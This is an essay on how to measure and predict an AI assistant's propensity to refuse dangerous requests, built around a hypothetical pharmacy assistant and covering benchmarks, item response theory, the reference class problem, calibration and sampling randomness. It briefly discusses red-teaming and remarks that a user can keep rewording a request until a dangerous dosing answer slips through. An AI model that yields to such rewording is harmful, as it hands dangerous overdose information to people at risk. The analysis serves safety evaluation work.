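Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark score to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping eight things into it, including a few tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and a hand, and counting how many react. Five of the eight react, so the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. The number rises with the heat of the tea, but it also depends on which objects happened to be at hand, and nobody can extend it to hotter drinks. They also cite Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025. Nearly half of these were meant to measure something whose definition was contested or missing, and fewer than one in six came with any statistical test.

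For harmful behaviour, the usual method is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke the system into misbehaving. Voudouris and colleagues object that this samples only a tiny part of the range of possible situations, limited to those the attackers think of. A successful attack doesn't show whether the system misbehaves readily or only under contrived pressure. The objection is right if the aim is to measure a propensity, but a red team usually aims to find a failure so that somebody can fix it, and one clear case is enough for that. Red teams also have reason to focus on the situations in which the system behaves worst, because real attackers look for them too.

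Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, is a more serious rival. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability that system j succeeds on question i as

exp(θⱼ − bᵢ) / (1 + exp(θⱼ − bᵢ))

where θⱼ is the system's ability and bᵢ the question's difficulty. The statistician estimates both from a table of who got what right. The pharmacy's curve has exactly this shape, with 5 in place of the ability and 0.6s in place of the difficulty. What differs is where the difficulty comes from. The pharmacy's raters scored s before anybody ran the assistant, whereas in the usual AI application a question is difficult only in the sense that many systems failed it.

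Voudouris and colleagues conclude that two questions may have the same difficulty for different reasons, and that the model doesn't show how to write a new question of a given difficulty. They also conclude that a system's estimated ability can shift when stronger systems join the comparison, even though the system hasn't changed. (If the Rasch model fitted perfectly, the gap between two systems would stay the same whichever other systems took the test, but real data seldom fit that well.) They object to how evaluators use the theory, not to the equations. Researchers who study human memory use similar models, but they use a theory of memory to predict which tasks will be harder.

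### Do such functions predict anything new?

The largest test so far concerns capabilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. The language model GPT-4o rated each question on 18 scales, mostly from 0 to 5 or more, for demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each question also had a nineteenth score for how hard its answer was to guess. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on.

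Fifteen language models then answered the questions. For each model, the researchers trained an assessor, a small program that predicts from the 19 numbers whether the model will get a question right. They compared it with two assessors that worked from the text of the question. One used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and the other was a version of Meta's Llama model trained further for this task.

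The table gives two measures, averaged over the fifteen models with more weight for the better ones. The first, AUROC, is the chance that the assessor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second, in brackets, is the calibration error, the typical gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates.

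| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| Retrained Llama | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings rank questions no better than the retrained Llama does, but they are better calibrated, and training took four seconds per model instead of 300 hours. They rank questions better than the Llama on material it has not seen. A model's average score, which is what is usually reported, can't rank individual questions, so its AUROC is 0.5. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which summarizes the version that *Nature* published in 2026, puts the accuracy of the predictions at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 71% of the 2025 questions correctly, so always predicting success would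 have been 71% accurate.

This is good evidence that demands carry over to new tasks, though less well for some models. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell only from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks. For o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues attribute this drop to a shortage of very hard questions. Today's leading models are far stronger than o1, so the test would need much harder questions to be informative about them.

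Zhou and colleagues also give a real example of a shifting average like the pharmacy's. Another of the models, Llama-3.1-405B, answered 62% of 3,785 science questions correctly. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would push its average below 40%, but its ability, which they define as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, would stay at 4.3.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend the method to propensities. More ability never hurts, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. The pharmacy's assistant should refuse to help with an overdose and should not refuse to repeat the dose printed on a packet of paracetamol. They therefore give each question a band, from l to u, within which a system's propensity θ should lie:

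P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), a sets how steep the sides are, and A scales the peak to 1. As the upper end of the band goes to infinity, the last factor approaches 1 and the formula becomes an ordinary ability curve. One of the questions offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A system that is too averse to risk takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500.

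The experiments covered twelve models and four propensities: a preference for red over blue, aversion to risk, introversion, and the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. Standing instructions pushed each model toward seven levels of each propensity, from −3 to +3. For most combinations of model and propensity, the level estimated from about 250 questions correlated with the instructed level at 0.9 or more. The exceptions included a model called Nemo, which hardly responded to instructions about introversion (0.12). These results show that the method can detect a tendency that someone has deliberately induced, which is easier than finding one that nobody knows about.

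The test of prediction again used assessors, first with only the 18 capability demands and then with propensity demands added. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, adding the demand about answering beyond one's knowledge raised the average AUROC by about 0.02. On six benchmarks not designed with propensities in mind, the gain was 0.0015 when the assessor had seen questions from the same benchmarks, which could easily be chance. When it had not, the gain was 0.019, and prediction improved for ten of the twelve models.

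So the gain is probably real but small, and it supports the proposal only indirectly. As Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe the set-up, the assessor receives ratings of the questions, not the propensity levels they had estimated for the models, so it would do just as well if those levels were inaccurate. The researchers expect propensities to matter more when models act as agents over long periods, but leave that for later work.

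### Who chooses the features

Neither study tests whether the features in π are the right ones. A feature can help to predict an outcome without being one of its causes, as umbrellas help to predict wet pavements. Zhou and colleagues took their questions from existing benchmarks, where the demands tend to rise and fall together. They did not take the fourth step that Voudouris and colleagues ask for, which is to vary one demand while holding the others fixed. They also report that six features predict almost as well as all 19, so success at prediction doesn't single out one list. The supplement to the 2026 version compares their list with rivals such as Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals, so the choice of features for capabilities has had some scrutiny, but Zhou and colleagues leave safety to future work.

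For propensities, the choice rests mostly on expert judgement. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides scales for 28 propensities, drawn largely from research on human psychology. They include altruism, need for power and psychopathy, but not a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. One language model wrote 8,376 questions, each with an intended band, and another rated them without seeing those bands. The intended and rated bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Romero and colleagues say this shows only consistency, since no independent right answer exists. The second model also rated each question only for the propensity that question was meant to measure, so nobody knows how many of the psychopathy questions are also about risk.

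(José Hernández-Orallo is an author of all four of these papers, including the one by Voudouris and colleagues, so independent groups still have to try the approach.)

Even in a toy example, it is easy to measure something other than the intended propensity. Voudouris and colleagues introduce theirs as a propensity for honesty, but the behaviour they propose to count is giving disallowed advice, which a system can do while being completely honest.

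Omitting a feature also brings back the problem with averages. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant is less cautious in Welsh than in English. At s = 5 it refuses 98% of English requests and 40% of Welsh ones, and about 83% of the test requests were in English. The testers, who didn't consider language as a feature, will find a refusal rate of 88% at s = 5, as their curve predicts. If the customer wrote her draft in Welsh, the curve overstates the probability that the assistant would have refused her by 48 percentage points.

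## Which cases an unasked question should be compared with

The pharmacy's testers would have predicted the reply to a Welsh draft better if they had compared the draft only with other Welsh requests. But they could also have grouped requests by tone, length, stated reason or drug, and each group may have a different refusal rate. Choosing which group to use is called the reference class problem.

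John Venn illustrated the problem of choosing a comparison group by asking how likely an invented man, John Smith, is to live another year. Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. When one group lies inside another, Venn preferred the smaller one, as long as it had enough members to give a steady average.

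Groups that merely overlap are harder. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis), and that John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, is deciding whether to go. Both statistics apply to him, but nearly all English consumptives could die in Madeira, or nearly all recover, and the figures would be the same. Venn answered that statistics describe groups, so nobody can conclude anything from them about John Smith himself. The standard statement of the problem, which Hans Reichenbach gave in 1949, is that one event belongs to many classes and they yield different probabilities.

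### Two refusal rates for one request

Suppose that the customer's draft is lost, and the pharmacy knows only what she remembers of it. She wrote that she was caring for her father and that the drug was on his prescription. The 2,000 test requests break down as follows:

| Kind of test request | Sent | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framed as a carer's question | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| Mentions a prescription | 400 | 398 | 99.5% |
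| Neither | 1,400 | 1,398 | 99.9% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,980 | 99% |

No test request had both features. Sampling error can't explain the gap between carers and prescriptions, because the Wilson intervals don't overlap (about 87% to 95% for carers and 98.2% to 99.9% for prescriptions).

These figures are compatible with very different refusal rates for requests with both features. The assistant might treat a carer with a prescription as someone with a good reason to ask, and refuse only 20% of such requests. Or it might send anyone who mentions a prescription back to the doctor, carers included, and refuse 99.5%. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) gives a medical example. A doctor may know what each of two drugs does alone, but a patient who takes both may get the sum of the benefits, no benefit or harm. Devanesan concludes that without some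 evidence about the interaction, no degree of belief about that patient is rational.

Some philosophers think we can do better than that. Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng would say that the probability lies somewhere between the two rates, so between 92% and 99.5%. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, combines the rates r₁ and r₂ into a single number:

r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

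The formula comes from pairing every carer's request with every prescription request and keeping only the pairs in which both got the same treatment. The customer's request, paired with itself, would have to be one of the pairs kept, since it can't be treated differently from itself. The formula gives the share of the kept pairs in which the assistant refused both requests, which is 99.96% for the pharmacy. John Pollock proposed a similar formula that also uses a base rate, and with a base rate of 99% it gives 95.9%.

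A statistician might instead assume that each feature changes the odds of a refusal by the same factor whether or not the other is present. The odds are 699 to 1 for requests with neither feature, 11.5 to 1 for carers and 199 to 1 for prescriptions. So the carer's framing divides the odds by about 61 and the prescription by about 3.5. With both, the odds are about 3.3 to 1, or a 77% chance of a refusal.

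Thorn's 99.96% is higher than the rate for any group in the table, which is hard to believe when the assistant refuses carers less often than anybody else. The formula counts 92% as evidence for a refusal only because it is more than half. Thorn offers the result as a reasonable degree of belief and doesn't claim that it matches the actual rate for requests with both features. The 77% may look more sensible than it should, because it rests on the untested assumption that the two features don't interact.

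### Narrow classes and homogeneous classes

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. If the customer had written only as a carer, the rule would give 92%, not the 99% for all requests. For overlapping classes, he advised against drawing a conclusion without statistics for the overlap.

The pharmacy can follow this advice, since its testers could write 400 requests with both features in an afternoon. Such data can't always be collected. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) discuss a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 people attending paid for admission. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person there who is both a Canadian and a former Boy Scout, so there is no further data to collect on whether people like him pay.

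Even for the pharmacy, running new tests only postpones the difficulty. The customer may also have written late at night, about an opioid, for an 80-year-old father, and each added detail requires another round of tests.

A narrow class can also mislead. Suppose we add the customer's request to the 16 carers' requests that the assistant answered. This class of 17 is narrower than the class of all carers' requests, and its refusal rate can't be more than 1 in 17, or about 6%. Nobody would use it to predict the reply to the customer, but Reichenbach's rule doesn't exclude it, because its statistics are perfectly reliable. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn credits Kyburg with noticing this problem. Later theories mostly dealt with it by allowing only suitable, "projectable" properties to define a class, without explaining which properties those are.

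Wesley Salmon proposed using the broadest homogeneous class instead. A class is homogeneous if no further division changes the probability. If carers who mention a prescription get different treatment from other carers, the class of carers isn't homogeneous and the pharmacy must divide it. If ending a request with "thanks" makes no difference, the pharmacy should keep requests with and without it in the same class. Roth and Tolbert point out that homogeneity is a claim about every possible division, so no finite amount of data can verify it.

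Software comes closer to Salmon's ideal than people do. If the customer's draft turned up, the assistant could be run on that exact text a thousand times, and the runs would differ only in their random draws of tokens, leaving little to divide them by. A doctor can't send John Smith to Madeira a thousand times. Devanesan similarly contrasts a hundred throws of one die, which are alike in every relevant respect, with a hundred patients, who are not. But repeated runs help only when the exact text is known. The two facts the customer remembers fit thousands of possible messages, which the assistant may treat differently.

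### Why propensities and beliefs need a class too

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide anyone's beliefs, not only those that define probability as a frequency. If he is right, a dispositional account can't avoid the problem and still guide belief.

Gillies's propensity theory requires someone to choose whether the repeatable conditions are "a carer asks" or "someone with a prescription asks", and the propensity to refuse may be different for each. Popper later appealed to the entire physical situation, which avoids that choice but gives little guidance on what probability to assign.

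Treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't avoid the problem either. Bruno de Finetti required only that a person's degrees of belief be coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability. In Devanesan's example, somebody who is 99% sure the sun will explode tomorrow passes this test if she is 1% sure it won't. Such a theory needs no reference class, but it would let the pharmacy believe anything about the customer's request. If de Finetti's followers add that beliefs should fit the known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. Hájek calls accounts that escape the problem in these ways "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions.

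Hájek then separates a metaphysical question from an epistemological one. The metaphysical question is whether the customer's request had a single probability of refusal, or only different probabilities depending on whether it is classed as a carer's request or a prescription request. The epistemological question is which of these probabilities the pharmacy should rely on.

Hájek thinks the metaphysical question goes away if conditional probability is basic. Textbooks usually define the probability of A given B from two unconditional probabilities:

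P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek treats conditional probabilities as basic, so there need not be an unconditional probability of refusal behind them. The probability of a refusal is 92% given a carer's request and 99.5% given a prescription, and these figures no more conflict than two distances to Lyon measured from different towns. Asking for the probability without a condition is like asking how far away Lyon is without saying from where.

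In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) similarly holds that every probability comes from a method that selects some facts about the case and ignores the rest. For example, doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. That number presumably came from statistics on women with a particular gene mutation, and doctors who used other categories could have given her a different number.

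None of this tells the pharmacy what to expect, and Hájek concedes that the epistemological question remains.

### Is the stimulus condition a reference class?

Describing a disposition requires naming a stimulus condition, which looks like choosing a reference class again. The assistant's disposition to refuse carers may differ in strength from its disposition to refuse people with prescriptions, and the customer's message would have been a stimulus for both. For accounts that count the proportion of possible cases in which the assistant would refuse, the stimulus condition is a reference class of possible cases rather than actual ones.

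The possible-worlds account of counterfactuals doesn't require anyone to decide whether she counts as a carer, because the closest worlds where she presses send contain her whole message. A dispositionalist who relies on this account avoids most of the metaphysical question, unless random replies cause problems of their own. The epistemological question remains, because the testers have results only for other messages and must decide which of them are good evidence about the unsent message.

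Her best reply is that causes narrow the choice. *The propensity theory* (2007) restates propensities using Judea Pearl's approach to causality and claims that this solves the reference class problem. On this view, a feature of the pharmacy case matters only if changing it would change the chance of a refusal. The colour of the customer's coat doesn't matter, since no information about it reaches the system. The peculiar class of 17 requests is excluded too, because being on a list of answered requests doesn't cause the assistant to answer.

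Testers can check for this kind of relevance directly by deleting the carer's framing from the 200 carers' requests, leaving everything else unchanged, and running them again. If the refusal rate rises from 92% to nearly 100%, the framing made the difference. If it stays at 92%, the cause was something else, perhaps that these requests happened to ask about more familiar drugs. Medical researchers can rarely do anything like this. Venn said that John Smith's lungs probably matter more to his health than his birthplace does, but he regarded this as knowledge from outside the statistics.

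Keeping only the causally relevant features shortens the list but does not always leave one class. Both the framing and the prescription may matter, and then the pharmacy needs results for the combination. Twenty yes-or-no features that all matter would give more than a million combinations. The approach may also be circular. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, observes that it is unclear which evidence is relevant without appeal to probabilities. Suppose that mentioning a prescription affects the assistant only when a carer does it. Testers who added a prescription only to other people's requests would conclude that prescriptions are irrelevant, because they had tested the wrong class of requests.

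### When two predictors disagree

Roth and Tolbert accept that data can't settle the problem for one individual, but argue it is much less serious for anyone who makes thousands of predictions.

Suppose that a chain of pharmacies builds a predictor, a program that gives each incoming request a probability of refusal. Nobody can check a single prediction of 0.97, because the assistant will either refuse or answer. But the chain can check averages. A predictor is ε-consistent with a class of requests if

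|average prediction in the class − refusal rate in the class| ≤ ε

With ε = 0.02, a predictor whose predictions for carers average 0.97 fails this check, because the assistant refuses only 92% of carers. The chain can correct it by lowering every prediction for carers by 0.05. This reduces the mean squared error of those predictions by 0.05², or 0.0025.

A predictor is multicalibrated if it is consistent with every class on a list at once. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 and showed that corrections of this kind always lead to such a predictor. Each correction lowers the overall squared error by at least a fixed amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end. The classes can overlap. A multicalibrated predictor can match both the 92% for carers and the 99.5% for prescriptions because it can give requests within the same class different probabilities.

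Two multicalibrated predictors can still disagree. For requests that involve both a carer and a prescription, one might give 0.95 and the other 0.20. If such requests are rare, both predictors will match the overall rates for carers and for prescriptions closely enough to count as multicalibrated. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) notes that multicalibration would leave a single predictor only if the data were infinite.

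Roth and Tolbert's main point is that the disagreement can be used to find a new class to check. If predictors A and B differ by more than ε on a sizeable share of requests, the chain can split those requests into two piles, one where A's prediction is higher and one where B's is higher. The larger pile contains at least half of the disagreements, and the two predictors' averages over it differ by more than ε. The assistant has only one refusal rate for that pile, so at least one predictor's average must be off by more than ε/2. The chain can find out which by sampling from the pile.

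For example, suppose the pile makes up a tenth of all requests, and A's predictions there average 0.95 while B's average 0.75. The chain samples 400 requests from the pile, and the assistant refuses 312 of them, or 78%, so A's average is 17 percentage points too high. The chain lowers A's predictions for the pile by 0.17, which makes A more accurate, and then looks for the next large disagreement.

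Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein developed this procedure in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022). It ends with two predictors that are at least as accurate as the originals and differ by more than ε on at most a fraction ε of cases. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 data points would be enough for the predictors to agree to within 0.05 on 95% of cases, if they start with a squared error of at most 0.1. The estimate leaves out constant factors, so the real number could be several times larger. But the number of data points needed doesn't grow with the number of features that the chain records about each request, even though the number of possible feature combinations grows quickly.

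So the chain never has to choose blindly between two equally well-supported predictors that differ widely on many requests. Still, *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) reports that two predictors can disagree about the best action in many cases, even after calibration aimed at the decisions themselves. If the chain sends every request with a predicted refusal rate below 0.99 to a pharmacist, predictions of 0.989 and 0.991 for the same request lead to different treatment.

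### What remains open about the customer's request

For many purposes, the chain needs only totals. Höltgen calls predictions calibrated for a set of events if they add up to the number of those events that occur. If the chain expects 10,000 dosing requests and its calibrated predictions of refusal add up to 9,900, it can expect about 100 answers, though it won't know which customers will get them. Venn's insurer could likewise have insured John Smith as an Englishman or as a consumptive and broken even over many customers, provided the mix of customers stayed the same.

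Höltgen points out that totals are enough only if each event matters equally. A wrong answer about an opioid may be far worse than one about a vitamin, so the chain would want predictions that are calibrated separately for each level of harm.

Roth and Tolbert's procedure gives no guarantee about the one message the customer wants to know about, because it lets the two predictors keep disagreeing about a small share of cases, and hers may be among them. Since none of the 2,000 test requests had both features, the rule of three suggests that such requests make up less than 0.15% of the population the testers sampled. By Roth and Tolbert's formula, shrinking ε to that size would take billions of data points. Writing new requests with both features would take far less work, but only because the pharmacy already knows which two features to combine.

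Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, gives a more general reason why averages can't settle a single case. Hu discusses risk scores, such as those courts use to predict whether someone will commit another crime. Each person belongs to countless groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them. For any imperfect predictor, one can define a group containing only the people it gets wrong, and the scores won't be calibrated for that group. So calibration within each racial group doesn't guarantee that a given score means the same thing for everyone, though many writers say it does.

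A prediction of 0.95 for the customer's request could therefore be right on average both for carers and for people with prescriptions, but far too high for carers with prescriptions. If the chain's two predictors both gave 0.95 for her request, their agreement would be weak evidence, because neither has been tested on a request like hers.

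## Whether a single unasked question has a definite answer when replies are random

Suppose the customer's draft turns up, and thousands of runs on her exact text show a 99% chance of a refusal. If she had sent it that evening, she would have received only one reply. Would that reply have been a refusal?

### Might and would

Lewis's account implies that "it would have refused" is false. For it to be true, the assistant must refuse in all the closest worlds where she presses send. In some of those worlds, the sampler draws tokens that form a dangerous answer. These worlds are as close to the actual world as the ones where it refuses, because no draw took place that evening for either to differ from. Lewis also held that "it would have refused" is true exactly when "it might not have refused" is false, and here the assistant might not have refused. "It would have answered" is false for the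 same reasons, so Lewis can say only that the assistant would have done one or the other.

Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, argues that the same reasoning applies to nearly everything people say with "would". He says that "chanciness undermines wouldiness", and he rejects the view that a high enough chance is sufficient. Take the rule that an outcome would have happened if its chance would have been above 95%, and suppose that 500 customers had all sent this message. Each would have had a 99% chance of a refusal, so by the rule each would have got one, and so all 500 would have got refusals. But the chance of 500 refusals is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 0.7%. The chance of at least one dangerous answer is therefore above 99%, so the same rule also implies that somebody would have got one.

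To avoid the contradiction, we must give up either the rule or the step that combined 500 separate claims into one. Hájek gives up the rule, since both Lewis's and Stalnaker's logics allow the combining step. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the contradiction returns with more customers.

Quantum physics appears to give almost everything a tiny chance of going wrong, so Hájek concludes that even "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false. He thinks people may still properly assert such sentences, and that they mistake being proper to assert for being true. Many philosophers find it absurd to call such sentences false. The problem in the pharmacy case doesn't depend on quantum physics, though, because a 1% chance of a dangerous answer matters in practice.

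If Hájek is right, the simple conditional analysis of dispositions fails, because hardly any glass *would* break if struck. The obvious repair is to put the chance inside the conditional. "If she had sent the request, the chance of a refusal would have been 0.99" is true because the model computes the same probabilities in all the closest worlds. Hájek accepts that a supposition can determine the chance of an outcome without determining the outcome.

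### Stalnaker's untossed coin

Stalnaker accepted a principle that Lewis rejected, conditional excluded middle:

(if A, would C) or (if A, would not C)

It follows from his assumption that there is always a single closest world where A is true. In that world the assistant either refuses or doesn't, so one of the two conditionals must hold. The principle fits ordinary speech. If a pharmacist says "it would have refused her" and a colleague says "no, it wouldn't have", most people take the colleague to mean that it would have answered her.

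Stalnaker accepted that there may be no right answer about how an untossed coin would have landed. Hájek reports that he contrasted two stories about Tweedledee and Tweedledum. In the first, they toss a fair coin, but a thief takes it before they can see how it landed. They disagree about the result, and one of them is right, though nobody will ever know which. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about whether it would have landed heads or tails. Stalnaker saw little reason to call either of them right in this case, unless some fact settled the matter. He could still keep his principle by saying that similarity leaves open which world is closest. It is then settled that one of the two conditionals holds, but not which one. Hájek goes further and says that both brothers are wrong in the second story.

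Stefánsson (2017) proposes that counterfactuals are true because of primitive modal facts, "counterfacts", which nobody can observe and which don't reduce to anything else. The customer's request could then have a definite answer despite the randomness. This view preserves our ordinary way of talking about what would have happened, but it has a serious drawback. No log, rerun or inspection of the weights could reveal the fact in question, so a pharmacy that accepted the view would still have only the figure of 0.99.

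### Unlikely outcomes and remarkable ones

Lewis didn't want chance to make ordinary claims about falling plates false. He suggested that a world is less similar to ours if it contains a quasi-miracle, an outcome that is both very improbable and remarkable. His example was a monkey that types a dissertation at random. Improbability alone isn't enough, since any other string of the same length is just as improbable.

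A thousand dangerous answers in a row to the customer's message would be a quasi-miracle, so Lewis can say that if 1,000 people had sent it, at least one would have got a refusal. But a single dangerous answer, which has a 1% chance, is unremarkable, so the worlds where the customer gets one are still among the closest.

John Hawthorne objected in 2005 that an outcome can be very improbable without being remarkable. A dropped plate that flies off sideways may form no striking pattern, and then Lewis has no reason to exclude it. Robert Williams, who defended Lewis against some of Hawthorne's arguments, agreed that the case against this version was strong. He replaced remarkableness with typicality, so that a world is less similar to ours if its outcomes, taken together, are not typical of the chances that produced them. This is an improvement because the truth about plates shouldn't depend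 on what people find striking. But it still gives no reason to exclude a dangerous answer in the pharmacy case, because a 1% chance typically produces an occasional dangerous answer.

### Settling for the chance

Brian Skyrms and Dorothy Edgington asked instead how confident we should be in a refusal, supposing that she sent the request. Hájek (2014) distinguishes the probability of a counterfactual from the probability of its "then" part given its "if" part. Skyrms and Edgington use the second, based on the chances before the moment in question. On their account, we should have 0.99 confidence in "It would have refused", whether or not it is strictly true.

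This makes the case of the 500 customers much less puzzling. Each of the 500 claims deserves a confidence of 0.99, while the claim that all 500 would have got refusals deserves less than 0.01, which is how probabilities ordinarily behave. The drawback is that "it would have refused" no longer works as a plain premise in an argument, because small doubts add up when somebody combines many such claims. For an auditor this is an advantage, since the doubts about an AI system really do add up.

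Edgington also allowed later events to matter. A driver whose car has broken down on the way to the airport complains that he would have been halfway to Paris if he had caught his plane. The mechanic has just heard that the plane crashed, and tells him that he would have been dead. The mechanic is right, although a crash was very unlikely when the plane took off. The crash didn't depend on whether the driver was on board, so it is reasonable to hold it fixed. The customer's request would need a similar fact, something in the computer that settled the draw and didn't depend on her pressing send.

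### Where the randomness comes from

Much of an assistant's randomness is artificial, so there may well be such a fact. The model gives each possible next token a score y, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula that includes the temperature T. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) states it as

P(token i) = exp(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T)

Suppose only two tokens matter, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer, and the refusal token has probability 0.99 at temperature T = 1. Raising T to 2 lowers this to about 0.91, and lowering T to 0.5 raises it to 0.9999. Companies often keep some randomness because, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains, text is more varied and more like human language when the most likely token isn't always chosen.

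The sampler then uses a random number, usually from a pseudo-random generator. This is a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so anyone who knew the probabilities, the seed and the generator's position in the sequence could predict the next token with certainty.

At temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, the seed has no effect and the same request should always get the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues report sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102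 tokens. At the 103rd, where the replies gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The cause is how computers round numbers. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The order of the additions inside a language model therefore changes its scores very slightly. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. Thinking Machines found that this explains the variation when a model generates text, rather than processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. When the team rewrote the routines so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the best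 version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

So at temperature zero, the reply to the customer could have depended on how many other people were using the server. The resulting numerical differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied for most likely. They would rarely turn a firm refusal into an answer, but if the model is about as likely to answer a request as to refuse it, they could determine which it does.

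### Does fixing the seed give a definite answer?

If the pharmacy uses the same seed for every request and installs the modified routines, the assistant always gives the same reply to the same text. There is then a definite answer to whether it would have refused the customer's draft or answered it, and running the draft once the next morning shows what that answer is. Hájek's argument from chance no longer applies, except to the tiny chance of a hardware fault, which exists on every machine.

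But this definite answer is weak evidence of how cautious the assistant is. If the customer had added a comma, the probabilities would have shifted slightly and the same random numbers might have selected a dangerous reply. Fixing the seed makes each reply repeatable but doesn't make the assistant safer. Across many small rewordings it may still give a dangerous reply about once in a hundred times, and somebody who wants the dose can keep rewording the request.

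Many services instead let one generator run continuously. The number that the customer's request would have used then depends on how many numbers earlier requests had taken. If we suppose that she pressed send at one exact moment, the generator's state at that moment gives a definite answer, and an engineer with complete records could work it out. This state is like the mechanic's plane crash, because it didn't depend on whether she pressed send. However, "if she had pressed send" doesn't name a moment, and a few milliseconds either way could change the reply. Hájek's second argument, which relies on imprecision instead of chance, applies here because a supposition that leaves such details open doesn't pick out one result.

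Other software takes a new seed from physical noise in the machine each time a request arrives. The customer never sent her request, so no seed ever existed for it, and she is in the same position as Tweedledee and Tweedledum after the thief took the untossed coin.

The seed can be treated either as part of the system that has the disposition or as part of the circumstances. If it is part of the system, the assistant with seed 42 and the assistant with seed 43 are two different systems, and each is certain either to refuse this text or to answer it. If it is part of the circumstances, there is only one assistant, and its disposition to refuse has a strength of 0.99.

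The second description is usually better. Temperature is part of the deployed system because changing it changes the probability of a refusal. Changing the seed only affects which possible reply the system gives, without changing that probability. No seed makes the system more cautious overall, since a seed that produces a refusal for one request may produce an answer for the next. Harding and Sharadin's rule gives the same result, because testers normally vary the seed between runs. But if the pharmacy builds a fixed seed into its product, that seed is part of the system under the rule, and a claim about how the product would have replied to one exact text has to take it into account.

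### Reusing the draw that was made

Suppose a different customer did send a request. The assistant had a 0.9 chance of refusing his wording, A, and it refused. With another wording, B, the chance would have been 0.6. Would the assistant also have refused if he had used B?

Running B again many times gives 0.6, but this ignores the refusal under A, which is evidence about the random number that the sampler drew. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, distinguish between asking what to expect from an action and asking what would have happened on a past occasion. They were interested in medical questions, such as whether a patient who took a drug and survived would have survived without it.

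To answer a retrospective question, they treat the outcome as a fixed function of the circumstances and some hidden noise. They first work out which values of the noise fit what happened, then change the circumstances, and finally compute the outcome again with the same noise. In the simplest version for two replies, the sampler draws a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and refuses if u is no greater than the probability of a refusal. The refusal under A shows that u was at most 0.9. Under B the assistant refuses only if u is at most 0.6. So

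P(refuses under B, given that it refused under A) = 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67

If the assistant had instead answered under A, u would have been above 0.9, so it would certainly have answered under B too. Averaging the probability of not answering under B over the two cases gives 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.6, which is the correct overall probability.

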